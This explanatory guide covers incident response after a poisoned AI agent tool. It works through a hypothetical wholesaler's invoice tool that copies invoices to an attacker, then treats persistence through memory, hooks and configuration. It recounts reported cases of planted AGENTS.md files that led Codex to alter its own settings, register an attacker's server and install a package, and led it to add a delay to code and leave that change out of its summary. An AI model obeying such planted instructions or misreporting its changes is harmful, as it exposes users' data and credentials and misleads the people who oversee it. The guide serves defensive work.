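The study's percentages are rough as well. One listing shows ToolHive covering every supply chain attack, while another shows no product covering them all. More broadly, the study found that most products examine tools and few protect the host or the network. The best product for the host layer covered only 38% of the attacks there. The check on invoice recipients has to run in the host application, so the wholesaler may have to build its own.

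## Removing a poisoned tool and what it left behind

Suppose the wholesaler's nightly check of the mail log finds a second recipient on the previous day's invoices. Deleting send_invoice would stop the copies, but it would not show how long they had been going out or undo any changes the tool had made elsewhere. Some cleaning steps also destroy evidence, so the order of the steps matters.

### The steps in order

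The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists disabling tools among the first ways to contain an incident. Replacing keys and validating the system come later, before the system goes back into use. The framework covers incidents from biased output to stolen models, so a poisoned tool needs a more specific list of steps.

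1. **Disconnect the tool.** Copy the configuration of every agent that uses the tool, then remove the tool's entry. Save and close open sessions, and save and clear the cached tool list, because an application may keep using old definitions after the server goes offline. If the server runs on the wholesaler's own machine, cut that machine off from the network but leave it switched on.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the definition as the agent received it, the installed package with its dependencies, the agent's memory and all logs. Record a hash of each copy so that any later change to it will show.
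3. **Date the first bad version.** Find the last version known to be clean and the first known to be altered.
4. **Identify the exposed sessions.** List every session since then that ran the altered code or loaded the altered text.
5. **Revoke the credentials the tool could reach.** Include passwords and tokens that belong to other tools but were within its reach.
6. **Search for further changes.** Check memory, configuration, instruction files and the other tools.
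7. **Restore from a verified copy.**
8. **Set a new baseline.** Read and fingerprint the definitions, packages and configuration entries again.
9. **Watch for recurrence.**

The wholesaler can revoke credentials before anyone has worked out when the tool was changed. It should export the mail account's access log and then change the account's password within the hour. It should enter the new password only on a clean machine, or the altered code may read the new password too. To find the other credentials, AI Investigations (2026), an anonymous playbook, recommends listing every account, tool and permission the agent held, using settings files and the pages where users granted access. It warns that operators routinely underestimate what they granted.

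The machine should stay on at first because switching it off erases its working memory, which holds the running programs and network connections. Portland State University's *Incident Response* says the most common mistake in the field is destroying evidence in the rush to stop an attack. Google Cloud describes a case in which a malicious project file led to code being downloaded and run in memory, so a copy of the disk might not include it.

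An organization also needs to decide, before an incident, who has the authority to disconnect a tool. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, engineers take a model offline, and an incident commander consults the legal team and is accountable for the decision. A small firm could let any employee disconnect a tool and consult others afterwards, since a harmless tool disconnected by mistake can easily be reconnected.

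### Disconnecting at once or watching first

A defender may want to leave the tool connected briefly to learn where the data goes and which other tools are involved. Disconnecting it suddenly can also warn the attacker, who may then shut down the server or quickly use any stolen credentials.

AWS's *Containment*, part of Amazon's guide for its cloud customers, repeats criteria for this choice from an older guide by NIST, the US standards agency, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of the service, and the time and resources a strategy takes. For the wholesaler, availability is a weak reason to wait, because employees can mail 20 invoices a day by hand. The damage grows steadily during the wait. If the agent runs 40 sessions in an eight-hour day and 30% of them call send_invoice, each hour of watching adds five sessions, one or two of which call the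 tool.

The wholesaler can get most of the benefit without that drawback by disconnecting the real agent and watching a copy that runs in isolation with invented customers and canaries. The copy should identify itself to the server as the old client did, because a server that counts each client's calls, as Deadbugz did, might return harmless definitions to a new client. The test may still fail if the attacker notices that the customers are new.

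Watching the real agent makes sense only if something else blocks the harm. For example, the mail service could hold every outgoing message until an employee releases it. That would hold back a blind copy, but not data that the model puts into a parameter and sends straight to a remote server. If the firm watches the agent, it should decide beforehand when to stop, such as after two hours or at the first sign of a new destination.

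### Counting the exposed sessions

The number of sessions to investigate depends on what the attacker altered. Suppose send_invoice was poisoned for 12 days. The agent ran 40 sessions a day during that time, and 30% of them called the tool.

| What changed | Exposed sessions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Code that acts when called | Those that called the tool | 12 × 40 × 0.30 = 144 |
| Description, loaded in every session | All | 12 × 40 = 480 |
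| Description, loaded only when needed | Those that loaded it | Between 144 and 480 |
| Results | Those that called the tool, and later ones that read anything saved from it | At least 144 |

An altered description exposes more sessions because it can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool, as in shadowing. A session in which an employee only looked up a customer's address may therefore be worth checking. The figure of 144 would also be too low for code that runs when the application starts the server, since every session that started the server would count.

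An exposed session is one in which harm was possible. To find out where harm happened, the wholesaler can search the recorded call arguments for the attacker's address or for text that an invoice doesn't need. Reading all 480 sessions at five minutes each would take 40 hours, compared with 12 hours for the 144. At the 1.5% attack success rate published for Claude Opus 4.8, about seven of the 480 sessions would have gone wrong, but a published rate can't replace the search because a particular poisoned tool seems to work nearly always or nearly never on a particular agent.

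The start date is often less certain than the example assumes. For an installed package, the exposure begins when the altered version first runs on the wholesaler's machine, which may be weeks after it was published. For a remote tool, the first unexplained recipient in the mail log gives only the latest possible start, because the code may already have been copying data in some other way. It is safest to count from the last date with good evidence that the tool was clean. If the wholesaler compared definitions only once a week, an altered description could have arrived up to seven days before the check that found it. Adding a full week to the 12 days would raise the total to 760 sessions, 228 of which called the tool.

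Customer notices also need to be organized by document rather than by session, because each affected customer will want to know which of its documents leaked. At 20 invoices a day, 240 invoices would have been sent in the 144 sessions. CoSAI makes the legal team accountable for these notices and has communications staff issue them.

### What outlasts the tool

Installed copies stay in place when a registry deletes a package, and there can be many. Zenity Labs found a family of malicious skills with more than 1.7 million installs, a figure that may count the same user more than once. TechRadar reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but that anyone who had installed them still had to delete them by hand. The wholesaler should search every machine that might have run send_invoice, including test machines and backups.

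A leftover configuration entry can be a security risk even after the package is gone. MITRE notes that attackers may re-create a trusted name in a public registry after its owner deletes or renames it, so that systems still using the old name fetch the attacker's version.

Memory can carry a false supplier account, or an instruction about where to send invoices, into sessions that never load the poisoned tool. If the entry is in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, and the wholesaler finds it a week after removing send_invoice, the agent will have read it in another 280 sessions. Conversation threads need checking too, since MITRE warns that a shared thread can affect several users over many sessions. Search indexes are harder to clean because an attacker can hide a false document inside an ordinary one, and nobody can then delete the false one directly.

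**Altered configuration.** Some coding agents let users set hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. According to the security company Tenable, a malicious hook can run every time a developer opens a session, yet it looks like a normal setting in a file that teams rarely review. CoderLegion's *I handed Claude Code the keys*, a post on a developers' site, describes a worm whose hooks stayed on disk after users removed the poisoned package and cleared the package cache. The post is a weak source, although it says three security firms traced the same files. Scanners may not help at first, since security engines failed for several days to detect the project file that Google Cloud described.

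Altered code that runs with an employee's permissions may also have edited other tools. The wholesaler should therefore compare all 20 tools with their approved versions, including those that have worked normally. MITRE adds that a changed configuration affects every agent that shares it, so a search limited to the invoice agent could miss part of the damage.

**Issued credentials.** A stolen token can still work from the attacker's own machine after the wholesaler has completely removed the tool. Configuration files often hold tokens and keys for several services, according to MITRE, so the wholesaler may need to revoke more credentials than the tool's permissions suggest. Changing a password does not always cancel the tokens issued under it. The wholesaler has to end the sessions that use those tokens separately, and look for accounts, mail-forwarding rules or access grants that the attacker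 created.

The agent's finished work can also be harmful. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library wrote an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex. The file made Codex add an unwanted delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. Deleting the library would not repair that program. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. That is a fair judgement of how the attacker gets in, but whoever cleans up also has to check what the agent produced.

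### A planted file that registers a server

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported that an instruction file it found in a customer's Downloads folder could get the agent itself to make a lasting change. The file was called AGENTS.md, a name developers use for files that give coding agents project instructions. Forever's software stopped the customer's agent before it could install a malicious npm package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). A website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

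Forever then reproduced the attack in its own tests. When a tester opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, the agent changed its own settings and then installed the package. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that the change registered an attacker's server, which Codex also loaded in later sessions in other folders and projects.

The package installation succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers mostly tested with a harmless program in place of the malware and ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine. The rate doesn't apply to every Codex user, because Codex acts on such a file only in a trusted folder. The Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Forever reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but its customers may not be typical.

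Anthropic's Claude Code was harder to manipulate. The researchers wrote a different file for it, meant to redirect traffic between the agent and its model through an attacker's server. This worked in about half of their tests and exposed the user's login token, which let them take over the account.

An instruction file is not a tool, so the first stage fits MITRE's category of altered configuration better than tool poisoning. But the registered server can offer tools to every later session, and cleaning up only part of the attack could leave it working:

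- If the user deletes the file, the server stays registered.
- If the user removes only the server, the file may make the agent register it again the next time someone opens the agent in that folder.
- If the user removes both, a stolen token still works.

The user should therefore deal with all three before starting any agent again. Forever advises anyone who finds such a file to assume their login token has leaked, replace it, and treat any computer that installed the package as compromised.

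The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its folder's instruction file is working as intended. This seems too generous, since an application could still require a person's approval before an agent registers a new server, as Cursor now asks for approval again when a configuration entry changes. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve the kind of settings change the researchers used.

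### Restoring the tool

The wholesaler should reinstall send_invoice from its own store of approved versions, using a release from before the first bad date. Downloading the newest version could bring the altered code back. Backups from the 12 days may contain it too. If a tool was malicious from its first release, the wholesaler has to replace it with a different tool.

If altered code had wide access to a machine, rebuilding the machine is safer than deleting suspicious files one by one. MITRE recommends building the isolated environment for an agent's tools from a clean base image before each run. This would also remove many changes before anyone noticed them, but not changes stored elsewhere, such as in shared memory or a mail account.

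Restoring memory to the day before the first bad version also discards 12 days of legitimate entries. If the system recorded which session wrote each entry, a reviewer could quarantine only the entries from exposed sessions and keep the rest. The reviewer would also have to trace copied information, because a later, unexposed session may have repeated a false account number in a summary.

Before employees use the tool again, the wholesaler should repeat the test with canary recipients and invented invoices. It should take the new baseline only after that test and the search of memory and configuration, because a fingerprint taken too early could record an attacker's change as approved.

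The wholesaler can watch for recurrence by setting alerts for the old server's address, the package name, the fingerprint of the poisoned definition and the attacker's email address. An attempt to use a revoked password is especially informative, because it suggests that someone outside the firm has it. These alerts take little effort to keep for years, but an attacker who changes all these details will avoid most of the alerts. MITRE also advises turning confirmed failures into regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned. The wholesaler could keep the poisoned definition and try it in isolation whenever the agent's model or application changes.

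### Records to keep beforehand

An investigation depends on records that someone decided to keep before the attack. The table lists the main records and what the wholesaler could not reconstruct without them.

| Record | What is lost without it |
|---|---|
| Every definition as received, with the time | When the text changed and which sessions loaded it. A remote server may since have gone back to the clean text |
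| Full call arguments | Which data the model handed over, and to which tool |
| Raw results | Whether a false value or instruction came from the tool or from the agent's own mistake |
| Versions of the model, application, packages and dependencies | Which code ran on a given day, and the means to repeat the test |
| Network destinations and message recipients | Where copies went, and when the first one left |
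| Changes to memory and configuration | Which session made a change, and what the entry was before |

CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* recommends collecting much of this in advance, including prompt logs, model activity, tool calls and changes to memory. MITRE adds installation commands and the identity of the agent, which help when several agents share a machine. The versions are the easiest to lose. AI Investigations warns that providers update models without notice, so within weeks nobody may be able to tell which version was running.

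If the traffic was encrypted, even a complete log of network destinations shows only that the tool contacted a server, not what the tool sent.

Deleting logs too soon makes it harder to tell which sessions exposed data. If the wholesaler kept full logs for only seven days, it would have none for the first five of the 12 days, which included 200 sessions, about 60 of which called send_invoice. The mail service's log might still show where those invoices went, but not what the model had read or passed to other tools. If the description had changed, the wholesaler would have to treat all 200 sessions as exposed and might have to warn customers whose data never leaked.

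How long to keep the records is a matter of judgement. Koi Security reported the postmark-mcp backdoor eight days after its release, while the npm campaign behind the package in the Forever case went unnoticed for about two years. Definitions, version lists and destinations take up little space, so the wholesaler could keep them for several years. Arguments and raw results are more sensitive, so it could keep them for only a few months, which would cover the 12-day example and limit the confidential data an attacker could steal.

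The records also need to be protected from the tools. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) points out that coding agents leave files on the user's machine that are often open to any program running with that user's permissions. An investigator can use these files as evidence, but altered code in a tool may have been able to read or edit them first. The application should therefore copy each record, as it is made, to a separate machine where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them.
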